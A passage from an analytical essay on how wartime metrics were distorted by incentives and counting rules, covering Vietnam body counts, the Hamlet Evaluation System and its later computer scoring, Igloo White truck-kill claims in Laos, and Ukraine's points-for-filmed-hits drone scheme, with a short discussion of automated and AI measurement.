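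r might have been that low for innocent reasons. Guerrillas needed their rifles, and survivors who couldn't drag a body away might still have saved the gun. A helicopter crew could count men lying in a flooded field without landing to search the mud. Porters and party officials may have carried no weapon. The other explanations are that units invented bodies or counted them twice, or that many of the dead were farmers.

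The prisoner figures offer a little evidence about how many of the dead were armed. Even if all 748 weapons came from prisoners and none from bodies, 1,831 of the 2,579 prisoners, or 71 per cent, would have had none. Some may have thrown their weapons away before surrendering, but the division was evidently capturing many unarmed people and recording them as enemy. The people it killed, often from further away and with less time to look, were probably not much better armed.

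This makes it less likely that lost rifles explain most of the gap. It doesn't distinguish unarmed members of the Viet Cong from civilians, and neither do the totals, in which both would appear as bodies without weapons. Other Americans' reactions suggest that the population suffered badly. Pacification officials were furious at the division's methods, which undid years of their work. Although Abrams said he preferred to measure the security of the population, he gave Ewell a promotion and a higher command.

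The ratio of captured weapons to reported bodies would also have become much less useful if the army had started to reward it. Units could have held back some captured rifles and reported one with each doubtful body.

### Could the total still have been right?

Edwin Moïse, who wrote *The War in Numbers*, accepts that body counts were often wildly exaggerated but doubts that MACV overstated total enemy losses. Units also missed some real deaths, and Moïse thinks these at least roughly balanced the reported deaths that had not happened, and perhaps outnumbered them.

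Let F be the number of false deaths in the total and U the number of real deaths missing from it. The total is off by F − U, so it is right if F and U are both 300,000.

The main evidence is a comparison with the other side's figures. The Americans claimed that 851,000 Communist soldiers had died by hostile action from 1965 to 1972. The Vietnamese government later gave its losses as 1.1 million dead and 300,000 missing. Moïse says only that the two are "not obviously inconsistent", and the comparison doesn't support much more than that. The Vietnamese figures cover the whole war, and they are so round that he suspects they are rough estimates. The government also had its own reasons to prefer one number to another. Still, its figures make it difficult to argue that MACV's total was several times too high.

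Askonas goes further and thinks the American estimates were off by no more than 15 or 20 per cent. His explanation differs from Moïse's. He says that artillery and bombing accounted for the largest share of the body count, and that assessments of those strikes were more controlled and cautious than infantry patrols' counts. Moïse thinks it was seldom practical to inspect such targets and count bodies. If he is right, even a cautious figure for an air strike was mostly an estimate by people who had not been there. The case of Kinnard's lieutenant and his random coordinates also casts doubt on the controls.

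On Moïse's account, MACV's total could match the real number of deaths only if many of the reported bodies were false. He reckons that American and South Vietnamese troops could have counted fewer than 500 of every 1,000 real deaths. For MACV's total to reach 1,000 after the 35 per cent allowance, units must have reported 741 bodies, so at least 241 of those, or about a third, were false. This treats the whole allowance as deaths, although some of it stood for men who were only disabled. Without any allowance, more than half of the reported bodies would have to be false.

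The balance between invented and missed deaths could also shift from month to month. Suppose units invent 300 deaths in March and miss 300 real ones. In April the air force doubles its bombing, and units again invent 300 deaths but miss 600. Enemy losses have risen by 300, but the reported total hasn't changed. A commander following a strategy of attrition needs to know about such changes as they happen, and a total that is accurate over eight years does little to help him detect them.

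### Two units and one correct total

Even a total that is right every month can conceal serious errors about the units that make it up. Here is an invented example with two of them:

| | Enemy killed | Enemy reported killed |
|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 100 | 40 |
| Unit B | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 140 | 140 |

Unit A might be fighting regular troops in the hills, where the enemy carries off most of his dead and artillery kills many out of sight. Unit B might be operating among villages, under a colonel who wants a promotion, and counting dead farmers as guerrillas. If Unit A reports 60 too few and Unit B reports 60 too many, the total of 140 is exact but the ranking is reversed.

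Based on these figures, headquarters would promote the wrong commander. It might also send its spare helicopters to unit B and tell unit A to copy B's methods. Checking the total against captured enemy documents wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the total is correct.

A general correction would not help either. If an analyst decided that body counts run 30 per cent too high and scaled both reports down, unit B would still come out on top, and the total would now be wrong as well. A single correction factor works only when every unit's reports are off by the same proportion, which is unlikely in an army that included both Weyand and Ewell. The same problem would affect a model trained on individual units' reports, because it learns from each report rather than from the total.

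### The surviving combat files

Many of those rows still exist. Under McNamara the Defense Department put a great deal of the war onto computers, and after the war it passed the files to the National Archives. The National Archives' *Electronic Records Relating to the Vietnam War* describes them. Four of the main sets on ground combat are:

| File | What it covers | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Situation Report Army (SITRA) | Ground combat operations | May 1966 – March 1973 |
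| Vietnam Database (VNDBA) | Ground combat in South Vietnam, whichever side began it | January 1963 – December 1969 |
| Viet Cong Initiated Incidents (VCIIA) | Selected data on incidents the enemy began | January 1965 – December 1968 |
| Ground Operations Reporting System (GORS) | Missions of the South Vietnamese army | 1967 – March 1973 |

Researchers have been slow to organise the files on ground combat in Vietnam. *Beyond body counts*, an article in the journal *Conflict Management and Peace Science*, describes itself as "one of the first systematic efforts" to clean, chronicle and visualise them. It was published in 2025, more than fifty years after the last American combat units left the country.

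A reader's picture of the war depends on which file they use. The VCIIA file leaves out every fight that the Americans or the South Vietnamese started. Anyone who used it alone would find that the enemy started every fight, even if every report in it were honest.

Some files have almost no documentation. Two large sets, one on actions begun by friendly forces and one on actions begun by the enemy, each come with four pages of notes and nothing from the agency that made them. The archivists can say only that the sets appear to contain, or may contain, data from a South Vietnamese reporting system. Where two agencies handed over versions of the same file, each version may hold records that the other lacks.

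Even the dates can be uncertain. The Archives' guide gives July 1967 as the start of the file on enemy base areas, while the National Archives' *Information About Records Relating to the Operations Analysis (OPSANAL) System* gives July 1966. Staff compiled that file from MACV's monthly progress reports, its annual campaign plan and a quarterly intelligence report, so the entries were already headquarters' summaries of other people's reports. Analysts then combined the file with others on air strikes and enemy incidents and used computer plotters to map the results.

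The number of records is a poor guide to the amount of fighting. SITRA holds 742,591 records. They average about 92,000 a year from May 1966 through the end of 1968, then rise to 145,249 in 1969. Yet American and South Vietnamese combat deaths in 1969, about 31,200, were slightly below the average for 1967 and 1968. Some of the growth in records probably came from changes in what units reported or what clerks entered.

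Errors in the computer files can badly mislead researchers, as the bombing records show. Taylor Owen and Ben Kiernan used wartime databases of bombing missions to estimate that the United States had dropped 2,756,941 tons on Cambodia, and other writers cited the figure widely. The databases included B-52 missions with fifty or more tons of bombs per aircraft, more than a B-52 can carry. Owen and Kiernan later disavowed the estimate. *The War in Numbers* gives 539,129 tons, about a fifth as much.

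That lower figure comes from studies that the Pentagon commissioned after repeatedly embarrassing itself by giving Congress wrong information about the bombing. Major General Raymond Furlong of the air force supervised the studies. They covered even operations whose records officers had deliberately falsified, such as the secret bombing of Cambodia that began in 1969, but left out some kinds of aircraft. Physical limits helped Furlong, since an aircraft can carry only so many tons. But a report of 250 enemy dead after a large battle is physically possible whether someone counted the bodies or a battalion commander made up the number to get a caller off the radio.

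## Rating places by questionnaire: the Hamlet Evaluation System

The Americans could not have learned from a body count, even an honest one, who ran a village after the troops left. In October 1966 McNamara asked the CIA for a computer system to measure this. He liked a paper form the Marines had been using near the border with North Vietnam, and he wanted similar information about each of the hamlets, the small settlements that make up a village. According to Young's *Computing War Narratives* (2017), the CIA got the request on a Monday and had McNamara's approval for its proposal by Friday.

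Three people then built the Hamlet Evaluation System (HES) in two weeks to meet McNamara's deadline of 1 January 1967. Belcher's *Sensing, Territory, Population* names them as Dorothy Clark and Charles Wyman, who worked for a contractor, and George Allen, the CIA analyst who later called the estimate of enemy irregulars a guess. The system ran for seven years, with revisions.

The information came from American officers who advised the South Vietnamese authorities in each of the country's 235 districts. Every month an adviser filled in a worksheet for each hamlet, usually with help from a Vietnamese official, and sent it through the province to MACV in Saigon. The first report described 11,830 hamlets as of 31 January 1967, about 50 per district. Advisers did not score the hamlets that the Viet Cong controlled, but the average adviser still had 34 hamlets to score and about 600 questions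 to answer every month.

### From eighteen answers to one grade

The worksheet had eighteen questions, nine about security and nine about development. For each question, the adviser chose one of five descriptions, from E (worst) to A (best). On economic programmes, for example, E meant none had started, C meant basic ones were under way and people were interested, and A meant most were well advanced.

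*List of Scanned Documentation* (2023), the National Archives' collection of manuals for the system, gives the arithmetic. An E earned one point and an A five, so a hamlet's total lay between 18 and 90.

| Total points | Grade | Condition of the hamlet, in brief | Official category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81–90 | A | Adequate defence, Viet Cong organisation gone | Relatively secure |
| 63–80 | B | Some threat, defence partly effective | Relatively secure |
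| 45–62 | C | Infrequent Viet Cong harassment | Relatively secure |
| 27–44 | D | Some Viet Cong taxation and terrorism | Contested |
| 18–26 | E | Viet Cong effective, some government control | Contested |
| Not scored | VC | Viet Cong control | Enemy-controlled |

One manual gives the example of a hamlet with three As, four Bs and two Cs for security, and two Cs, four Ds and three Es for development. That makes 37 points for security and 17 for development, a total of 54, which is a C. A hamlet with the two sets of answers swapped would get the same grade, despite its poor security. In principle, a hamlet could have the worst possible answer to all nine security questions and still count as "relatively secure" if it had a B for all nine development questions.

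RAND's *Item Analysis of the HES (Hamlet Evaluation System)* suggests that security and development should not have been averaged together. It found that these two underlying factors accounted for about 95 per cent of the variation that the eighteen questions had in common, so two scores would have kept most of the information in the answers. MACV did calculate separate grades for security and development, but its overall grade combined them. Another possible explanation for RAND's result is that advisers in a hurry formed one impression of a hamlet's safety and another of its prosperity, then filled in all eighteen answers to match.

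Some useful information never affected the grade. Advisers recorded how confident they were in their answers, but a C that an adviser doubted counted as much as one he was sure of. The file also recorded whether any American or Vietnamese official had visited the hamlet that month, with "none" as an option. Clerks in Saigon then put each hamlet on a single 80-character punch card, which left little space for an adviser's written remarks. Cards sometimes went missing, and the machines often broke down.

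### From grades to a national percentage

The computer could print a map showing each hamlet's grade at its location. Officials also wanted a single figure for the whole country, which they usually calculated by adding up everything graded A, B or C. The counts in *The War in Numbers* can be used to calculate this figure for both hamlets and people.

| Date | Hamlets graded A–C | Share of hamlets | Share of population |
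|---|---|---|---|
| January 1967 | 4,700 of 11,830 | 40% | 55% |
| January 1968 | 5,331 of 11,846 | 45% | 62% |
| May 1968 | 4,679 of 11,563 | 40% | 56% |
| January 1969 | 6,851 of 11,347 | 60% | 70% |
| January 1970 | 9,174 of 11,340 | 81% | 90% |

In January 1967, the same worksheets showed the government holding two-fifths of the hamlets but more than half of the people. Both figures are correct; they differ because hamlets ranged from about 50 people to 20,000, and the government tended to hold the larger ones.

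The percentages also depend on which hamlets and people are counted. The January 1969 figures leave out 1,668 hamlets listed as "other", most of which had probably gone unrated because nobody had done the work. Including them lowers the secure share from 60 to 53 per cent. In January 1968 there were 916 such hamlets, and including them lowers that year's share from 45 to 42 per cent. The improvement over the year is then 11 points instead of the 15 shown in the table. The population total for January 1970 includes people in cities and is almost six million higher than the total a year earlier, so the rise from 70 to 90 per cent compares two differently defined populations.

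A bigger problem is that the percentage could rise because hamlets had disappeared. Suppose there are ten hamlets of 100 people each, and five are secure. If bombing drives everyone from two of the insecure hamlets into the secure ones, the secure share rises from 50 to 63 per cent of hamlets (five of the remaining eight) and from 50 to 70 per cent of people (700 of 1,000), although no hamlet has become safer.

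This happened on a large scale. Belcher quotes George Allen, who estimated in 1985 that about 2,000 hamlets had been "wiped off the maps", largely because American bombing forced people to leave or die. At a press conference in December 1967, a journalist pointed out to Robert Komer that the number of people newly counted as secure that year, 500,000, matched the number who had gone into refugee camps. Komer did not deny that these might be the same people. He said refugees who moved into a secure area did improve the figures, at least for security. His reading of "secure population" is defensible, but a reader in Washington would probably have assumed the government had made half a million people safe where they lived.

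### Why the ratings ran high

According to *The War in Numbers*, the ratings tended to be too favourable mainly because American and Vietnamese officers could influence the ratings of areas they were responsible for, and their careers went better if those areas seemed to be improving.

Advisers could feel pressure to misreport even when no one asked them for a false answer. Young retells how one adviser downgraded four hamlets, received a "barrage of cables" from Saigon demanding an explanation, and spent the next couple of weeks defending his decision. He said it might be "a long time in hell" before he downgraded another. If upgrades pass without comment and downgrades bring weeks of extra work, advisers can distort the trend by leaving old grades unchanged. Suppose that every month in one district, one hamlet rises a grade and another falls a grade. An adviser who reports every rise but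 only half of the falls will show a net gain of six grades after a year, although the true net change is zero.

Senior officers knew about the problem. They set targets for the ratings, and in 1968 Abrams told William Colby, then head of the pacification programme, that some people under pressure to meet the targets had "leaned a little bit over backwards" to see the good side.

The other reason was selection, because the government might not list a place as a hamlet if the Viet Cong controlled it completely and the government had no administration there. During 1967 the Americans found hundreds of hamlets missing from the official lists and added them. This error was probably the smaller one. Adding 500 Viet Cong hamlets to the January 1967 report would lower the secure share from 40 to 38 per cent. If one in five of the hamlets graded C really deserved a D, the share would fall to 35 per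 cent. Adding the missing hamlets made each new report more accurate, but it also made the trend look worse than it was, because the earlier totals had left them out.

Advisers also made unintentional mistakes. Few spoke Vietnamese well, so they depended on local officials whose own work was being assessed. Representative John Tunney, who reported to Congress on the system in December 1968, described it as "garbage in, garbage out". He pointed out that advisers left after twelve months and that their replacements had little training. Villagers had good reason to be careful when a foreign soldier in uniform asked them about the Viet Cong, since anyone seen helping him could be killed.

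The share of hamlets rated secure fell from 45 to 40 per cent between January and May 1968, after the Tet Offensive, cancelling the previous year's gains. Enough advisers were evidently willing to report bad news when it was obvious. *The War in Numbers* judges the hamlet ratings probably more realistic than either the body count or MACV's estimates of enemy strength. Colby described the system as not "a precise thermometer" but handy for comparing times and places.

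### Early tests of the ratings

In 1968 the Simulmatics Corporation, a research company working for the Defense Department, tried to find out how good the ratings were. Its team of Americans and Vietnamese compared the advisers' reports from April 1967 with other evidence. They visited hamlets, searched records and asked residents and hamlet chiefs for their opinions. They concluded that advisers did not all grade by the same standard, so a B in one district might have been a C in another.

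The team also interviewed forty advisers. All of them said they had tried to be honest, and four (10 per cent) tended toward optimism about the war. That share may be too low, because the interviews could identify only advisers who knew they were optimistic and were willing to admit it. The comparison with residents and outside observers was a much better test because it did not rely on the advisers to judge themselves. The study's main author, Ithiel de Sola Pool, was not a complete outsider, since he had founded Simulmatics and had worked on earlier Pentagon projects in Vietnam, including the strategic hamlets programme, which moved farmers into fortified settlements.

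Advisers applied different standards, so comparisons between districts were doubtful even within a single month. If each adviser kept to his own standard, the ratings could still show whether a particular hamlet was getting better or worse. But advisers stayed for only a year, and a hamlet's grade could change because a stricter officer had arrived.

### The revised system, HES/70

MACV responded by taking the grading away from the advisers. The revised version, HES/70, had 169 mostly factual questions, some monthly and some quarterly. A computer in Saigon turned the answers into grades. MACV began testing the system in July 1969 and put it into full use in 1970.

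Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, have reconstructed the scoring from computer tapes and uncatalogued military papers. The program sorted most of the questions into nineteen groups, each covering one subject. For each group it began by assuming that the hamlet was equally likely to belong to any of five classes, from A to E. It then changed these probabilities using Bayes' rule, which says how much to revise a belief after a new piece of evidence:

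P(class | answers) ∝ P(first answer | class) × P(second answer | class) × …

Here is how that works with two questions and made-up numbers. The adviser answers "yes" to both.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of "yes": did the Viet Cong collect taxes here? | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Chance of "yes": did the hamlet chief sleep here? | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
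| Probability of each class after both answers | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.18 |

The program counted an A as five points and an E as one point, then calculated an average score. After the tax question alone, the average is 1.8, which rounds to 2, a D. The second answer raises it to 2.6, which rounds to 3, a C. The program did this for all nineteen groups, then merged the rounded scores two or three at a time until one grade remained. When it merged two scores, it averaged them and rounded down.

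Factual questions could reduce the differences between strict and lenient advisers. Two officers may disagree about whether a hamlet's defences are "partially effective", but they are more likely to agree about whether its chief slept there. People could still answer the new questions falsely, and an adviser who had never visited the hamlet still had to rely on a Vietnamese official's account.

Central scoring made it harder to aim for a particular grade, because the probabilities were secret and an adviser who wanted a B could not tell which answers would produce one. But anyone could guess that reporting fewer Viet Cong attacks would look better. Young reports that in early 1972 a review committee was still worried about the "sudden upgrading of long-term enemy strongholds". Computer scoring may even have made one kind of bias worse, because multiplying the probabilities treats every answer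 within a group as separate evidence about the hamlet. If one optimistic adviser shaded ten answers, the program counted them as ten independent signs that things were going well.

Using the same formula everywhere made districts easier to compare, but didn't guarantee that the scores were accurate. Their accuracy depended on the probabilities in the formula, which MACV got by surveying officers. Dell and Querubin found that the officers' estimates varied widely. The designers discarded the most extreme estimates and averaged the rest.

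The new files also had a code for "unknown", a smaller but quite valuable change, which advisers could use when they didn't have an answer. Schwarzkopf didn't have that option when headquarters radioed him for a body count.

Under HES/70, advisers still did not survey hamlets under Viet Cong control. By then these hamlets made up only about 3 per cent of the monthly records, compared with a third of all hamlets in the first report. People with an interest in the result also still did the reporting. This conflict of interest became more obvious after the American advisers withdrew and South Vietnamese officials took over reporting on their own government's performance.

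In 1971 the Pentagon changed the formula again, giving more weight to political matters such as terrorism and the Viet Cong's local organisation, and less to the economy. Because the files kept the answers as well as the grades, analysts could recalculate the scores in other ways. One Pentagon group used only about ten of the answers to build its own measure of who controlled each hamlet. Under the original system, analysts could have reweighted the advisers' opinions but not recovered the facts behind them.

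### What researchers have done with the ratings

Several political scientists and economists think the later data are good enough for research. In *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam*, Kalyvas and Kocher (2009) used these data to study when the two sides killed civilians. They treated civil war as a contest for territory, expected the kind of violence in a place to depend on who controlled it, and found that it did. This would have been very hard to test without hamlet ratings, because most civil wars leave no monthly record of who controlled thousands of small settlements.

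Kalyvas and Kocher's measure of control has five steps, from full government control to full rebel control. In *temp/clean-kocher.R*, a script that another researcher wrote for their published data, the measure comes from a variable that the National Archives' manuals identify as the HES/70 security score. The data on selective killings are in the same file. Their analysis depends on the scores putting hamlets in roughly the right order, though not on every grade being right. It also depends on errors about control being mostly unrelated to errors about killings, which is harder to accept because the same adviser supplied both. If he avoided a dangerous hamlet, he might have misjudged who ran it and also missed the murders there. A murder could also lower the security score and so help create the pattern that it appears to confirm.

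Dell and Querubin asked whether bombing weakened the Viet Cong. They could not simply compare bombed hamlets with others, because the air force tended to bomb places where the Viet Cong were already strong. Instead, they used the rounding in the hamlet grades. Air force planners considered these grades when they assigned missions in advance, but saw only the final letter. A hamlet scoring 4.49 on some subject could come out as a B while an almost identical one scoring 4.51 came out as an A. Whether a hamlet fell just above or just below such a cutoff was close to chance.

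Scoring just below a threshold raised the share of months with bombing or shelling near the village's homes in the next quarter by 5.4 percentage points, from an average of 28 per cent. Dell and Querubin estimate that going from no strikes to the average level raised the chance that a village had a Viet Cong guerrilla squad by 27 points, compared with an average of 38 per cent. They estimate that it also lowered the chance that the local government collected taxes by 25 points and reduced access to primary school by 16 points.

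This method can work even if the ratings were heavily inflated, as long as hamlets just above and just below a line were otherwise alike. Advisers could hardly have pushed a hamlet across a line on purpose, since they didn't know the probabilities and nobody printed the unrounded scores. Dell and Querubin also checked the method against the 1969 trial, when the computer calculated grades but MACV did not distribute them. In that period, falling below a line made no difference to the bombing.

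Dell and Querubin still had to assume that the grade affected hamlets only through air strikes. They looked for an effect on ground troops and found little. A more difficult problem is that many of their outcomes, and their main measure of bombing, came from the same questionnaires. If advisers reported more Viet Cong activity after a strike to justify it, or less to show that it had worked, the estimates would be wrong. Dell and Querubin know of no evidence that advisers did either, and they found similar patterns in military records and in opinion surveys by Vietnamese interviewers.

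The size of the effects is less certain than their direction. Over the longer run, falling below a line raised the share of months with strikes by only 4.4 points, while the average hamlet had strikes in 26 per cent of months. Estimating the effect of going from no strikes to the average means extrapolating to about six times the observed difference and assuming that the effect grows in proportion. The estimate also applies mainly to hamlets about which planners knew little, because they would have bombed a known headquarters whatever its grade.

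Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas (2011), who examined bombing in September 1969, also found that Viet Cong activity rose in the following months. They used Viet Cong activity in July and August to predict where bombs would fall. Dell and Querubin object that this earlier activity could easily affect later activity without any bombing. Their criticism seems right, and it makes their own agreement with the conclusion more useful.

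If they are right about the bombing, the ratings were part of a feedback loop. A low grade brought more air strikes, the strikes strengthened the Viet Cong, and the next quarter's answers produced another low grade. Even if each grade was accurate, the air force would have been undoing pacification by choosing targets with the grades meant to measure it.

### What the worksheet left out

Belcher thinks arguments about accuracy miss the more serious problem. He argues that the system turned advisers into "embodied sensors" who learned to notice only what the worksheet covered. It reduced the lives of several hundred people to one letter on a map. He calls this a form of violence in itself, and argues that commanders planned operations as if the map were the country. More honest advisers would not have solved this, since they would have filled in the same worksheet.

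The official Hamlet Evaluation System manual defines people in "relatively secure" hamlets as "generally pro-GVN", or supportive of the South Vietnamese government. Advisers answered eighteen questions on subjects such as guerrilla units, clinics and schools, but none on whom the residents supported. The description of their loyalty came from the manual's definition, not from the advisers' answers. At his press conference, Komer did not deny that a hamlet might look secure because its young men were dead or away fighting, even if everyone left in it favoured the Viet Cong.

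The loss looks smaller when the system is compared with the narrative reports it replaced. Advisers wrote these before 1967, some of them hundreds of pages long, and by Belcher's own account few commanders read them. He also acknowledges that the designers wanted numbers partly to guard against prejudice. A RAND researcher who interviewed 320 advisers in the early 1960s found many who thought the Vietnamese lazy and devious, and advisers could easily include such opinions in a narrative report.

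On the back of the worksheet, advisers could also record misconduct by American and South Vietnamese troops, corrupt or tyrannical officials, unfair taxes and the problems of refugees. None of these counted toward the hamlet's grade, though clerks coded many of them into the computer file. They were some of the best clues to why a village might turn against the government.

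## Replacing the human reporter with sensors and video

The adviser who spent weeks justifying the downgrading of four hamlets had a good reason not to downgrade a fifth. The main attraction of collecting data automatically, with microphones or cameras, is that it doesn't depend on a person with such an incentive. *Modern Solution, Ancient Problem* (DeWees, 2018), an article on the website War on the Rocks, applied this argument to AI. DeWees was a US Air Force captain studying judgement and decision-making at Harvard.

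### The argument that machines measure without motive

DeWees begins with the psychological finding that people facing a very hard question tend to answer an easier one without noticing. "What effect did this attack have?" is very hard because the answer depends on what the enemy now intends to do. An officer may instead answer "What do I want the effect to be?" or "What does my boss want it to be?" DeWees describes this as confusing the goal of success with the goal of accuracy.

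DeWees argues that a program trained for one narrow task cannot make that swap. If it measures fear in enemy voices, it will not change its estimate after a battle "in order to send good news up the chain of command". He thinks software could also correct people's tendency to imagine one typical enemy instead of many different ones. People also judge an attack by what they can see here and now, while he thinks software could follow reactions across a whole region for weeks.

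His case is also stronger because a program can apply one standard everywhere, which the hamlet advisers did not. An instrument can also keep its raw signal so that someone can check the conclusion years later, which is impossible with a body count that a lieutenant radioed in from a flooded field.

DeWees acknowledges that his argument depends on proper training. Someone has to label recordings as fearful or calm before a program can learn the difference, and a labeller who wants good news can label fearful recordings as calm. DeWees also warns that data covering only favourable outcomes would produce biased answers, and that a commander can still misuse an accurate measurement.

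### From a vibration to an air strike

The air force had already tried automatic collection on a large scale in Laos. North Vietnam supplied its troops in the South along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a web of roads and tracks through the jungle. In 1966 McNamara, by then doubtful about bombing the North, took up a proposal from university scientists to watch the trail with electronic sensors. The system, Igloo White, began operating in late 1967.

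Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004) describes the equipment. Aircraft dropped the sensors in strings of five or six. The most common type stuck in the ground like a dart and picked up vibrations. Others picked up the sounds of engines and voices, and some of these hung in the trees from camouflaged parachutes. Aircraft circling overhead relayed the signals to a surveillance centre at Nakhon Phanom in Thailand, where two IBM computers matched each signal to the position of its sensor. Analysts then tried to distinguish signals caused by trucks from those caused by wind, thunder and frogs.

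A string of sensors showed a convoy's direction and speed. If two sensors are 300 metres apart and the second responds a minute after the first, the trucks are travelling at 18 kilometres an hour and should reach a point three kilometres further on in ten minutes. According to *The War against Trucks*, an official air force history (Nalty, 2005), trucks that set off the first sensors in a string but not the last had probably turned onto a road missing from American maps.

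In bad weather, staff at the centre used these forecasts to direct jets to a point on the road at a particular time, under a programme called Commando Bolt. An air force general explained in 1971 that the sensors could not pinpoint each truck, so the aircraft covered a whole zone with bombs.

The automatic part of Commando Bolt ended when the bombs fell. Project CHECO (2020), a secret air force study of the 1970–71 dry season, since posted on a gunship website, acknowledges that aircrew reports were the only available measure of what the operation achieved. Weather hid the results of nearly 40 per cent of its strikes on trucks. In 2,586 strikes, crews claimed to have destroyed 338 trucks, about 2 per cent of all the trucks claimed as destroyed that season. General Alton Slay doubted that anyone could prove they had "killed a single truck" this way.

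Most claims came from AC-130 gunships, slow and heavily armed aircraft that hunted at night with television and infrared cameras. The surveillance centre advised the crews about traffic, but they mostly found their own targets. Igloo White had automated the search for traffic, but the crew that fired at a truck still reported the result and would get the credit for a success.

### How a truck became a kill

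Seventh Air Force, the command in Saigon that ran the bombing, reported about 6,000 trucks destroyed or damaged in the 1968–69 dry season, 10,000 in 1969–70 and 20,000 in 1970–71.

Part of the last jump came from a change in how the gunship crews counted. In late 1970 they began to report a truck as destroyed if a 40-millimetre shell hit it directly, whether or not anything burned, and as damaged if a shell landed just short. No higher headquarters had ordered the change; the crews expected their better ammunition to wreck a truck. Near the end of the season, the air force tested this assumption at Bien Hoa in South Vietnam by having gunships fire at American trucks. Near misses did little except flatten tyres, and some direct hits caused only minor, easily repaired damage.

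Seventh Air Force then ruled that a truck had to explode or burn to count as destroyed. It did not revise the season's official total, but it estimated what the new rule would have produced. In that estimate, the gunships' count of destroyed trucks fell from 10,112 to about 4,595, and their count of damaged trucks rose from 2,629 to 6,137. The earlier, looser definition was enough to more than double the count of destroyed trucks, even if the crews exaggerated nothing they saw.

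There had been a clue in the data, because the number of trucks claimed doubled between 1969–70 and 1970–71 while the fires and secondary explosions that crews reported with them fell from about 22,000 to 16,000, or from 2.2 per claimed truck to 0.8. Colonel William Fairbrother, who commanded a special operations wing, later insisted that "if the thing didn't blow or burn" it was not a kill. That may have been true of his own crews, but the AC-130s made about 60 per cent of the 1970–71 claims under the looser rule.

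Even a burning truck was not always a total loss, because the cargo might burn while much of the truck survived, and the North Vietnamese could salvage the parts. Gunship crews used "destroyed" to mean that they had seen the required signs, but a reader in Washington would naturally take it to mean that North Vietnam had one truck fewer.

### Checking the claims

In 1969–70 a reconnaissance wing received requests to photograph 4,747 claimed truck kills. It got good pictures for most but confirmed only 171, or 3.6 per cent. Some crews had given the wrong coordinates, and the North Vietnamese moved wrecks under the trees, so the true share was probably higher. Even allowing for both, the wing's commander thought he should have confirmed many more. Gunship crews also tried to videotape their attacks, but fires and explosions tended to blind the cameras, and analysts could verify no more than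 half the reported hits.

The sensors were more useful for checking claims than for aiming bombs. They counted trucks entering Laos from North Vietnam and trucks going back, which allows a rough estimate of losses:

trucks lost = trucks in − trucks out − growth in the number working in Laos

In 1970–71 the sensors showed about 4,500 more trucks entering Laos than leaving. Analysts added 1,500 for trucks that the sensors had missed or that were already there, bringing the total to 6,000.

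Seventh Air Force had rejected a similar comparison the year before because many trucks used roads without sensors. The objection was fair, but it undermined the command's other figures. If 16,226 trucks had been destroyed and the fleet in Laos had stayed the same size, the sensors must have detected only 4,500 of the replacements and missed about 11,700. Yet Seventh Air Force relied mainly on sensors near the southern borders to estimate that just 12 per cent of the supplies entering Laos reached South Vietnam and Cambodia.

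The crews' claims also affected that estimate. Staff took the number of trucks the sensors detected on the way out of Laos and subtracted those that crews reported destroyed between the sensors and the border. Inflated claims therefore made the flow of supplies look smaller, though most readers would have assumed the figure came from machines.

Other agencies distrusted the claims and reduced them by rule of thumb. CIA's *Logistics Impact of Interdiction Operations in South Laos* (1970) warned that data from pilot reports were almost bound to have wide margins of error. According to CIA's *North Vietnam's Trucks and the War*, intelligence agencies in Washington calculated "effective" losses as 75 per cent of the trucks reported destroyed plus 25 per cent of those reported damaged. Air & Space Forces Magazine says the CIA and its Pentagon counterpart, the Defense Intelligence Agency, discounted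 75 per cent of the claims, which may be a misreading of this formula. It also quotes Senate staff who found that most officials took off about 30 per cent.

| Basis of the estimate, 1970–71 dry season | Destroyed or lost | Damaged |
|---|---|---|
| Aircrew reports | 16,226 | 4,700 |
| The same reports under the stricter gunship rule | about 11,000 | about 8,000 |
| The Washington formula applied to the aircrew reports | about 13,300 | – |
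| Sensor counts of trucks entering and leaving Laos | about 6,000 | – |

The formula still leaves more than twice as many losses as the sensors suggest. A fixed discount also doesn't adjust for changes in the counting rules, because it removes the same share whether crews need to see a fire or only a hit. The National Security Council's *Laotian Logistics and the Intelligence Community* (1971), a staff memo to Henry Kissinger, used a better test by comparing claimed losses with the roughly 2,500 trucks needed to operate the trail. Even allowing for repairs, the claims up to early March implied that North Vietnam had replaced that entire fleet three times since October.

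The air force historian Eduard Mark has partly defended the claims. He found that North Vietnam imported roughly as many trucks as the air force said it had destroyed in Laos, though he accepts that this does not prove the claims. Another reason for the large imports of 1971, according to Nalty, is that North Vietnam was preparing to invade the South the following spring. Four-fifths of the Soviet trucks arrived at least six weeks before the invasion. The air force certainly destroyed a great many trucks, but the sensor estimate, despite its gaps, is more believable than the crews' total.

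### Ukraine's points for filmed hits

A drone's camera can often show the result of an attack up close, and Ukraine rewards its units for the footage. Under the Army of Drones Bonus scheme, units earn "ePoints" for confirmed hits and exchange them for drones, ground robots and jamming equipment in an online shop, Brave1 Market. The head of Brave1, the government agency that devised the competition, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026): "The more you destroy, the more you receive."

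The rewards are large. According to *Over 500,000 drones ordered by the military through Brave1 Market*, a release from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, more than 400 units ordered equipment worth over 33 billion hryvnias in less than a year. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's "points-for-kills" procurement system has delivered 181,000 items to the front* reports that about 95 per cent of drone units use the system to supplement their normal supplies. The military also ranks drone units by points every month.

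To claim points, a unit enters the hit in DELTA, the military's battlefield information system, and Brave1 verifies it, according to the technology site dev.ua. By May 2026 each claim needed at least two supporting videos. One is often not enough because an attack drone's picture turns to static on impact (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). A second drone can film what happens next.

These videos are much better evidence than MACV had for a body count. A Ukrainian officer who wanted to invent 250 dead would have to fake 250 sets of videos. The person checking them is outside the unit but not independent of the scheme, since Brave1 designed it and has an interest in its success. The checker can still make mistakes, because a man who falls may be wounded or unhurt, and a vehicle may already have been a wreck, as some of the trucks in Laos seem to have been. The scheme also rewards wounding soldiers,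 so not every rewarded hit is a death.

### What the price list does to the record

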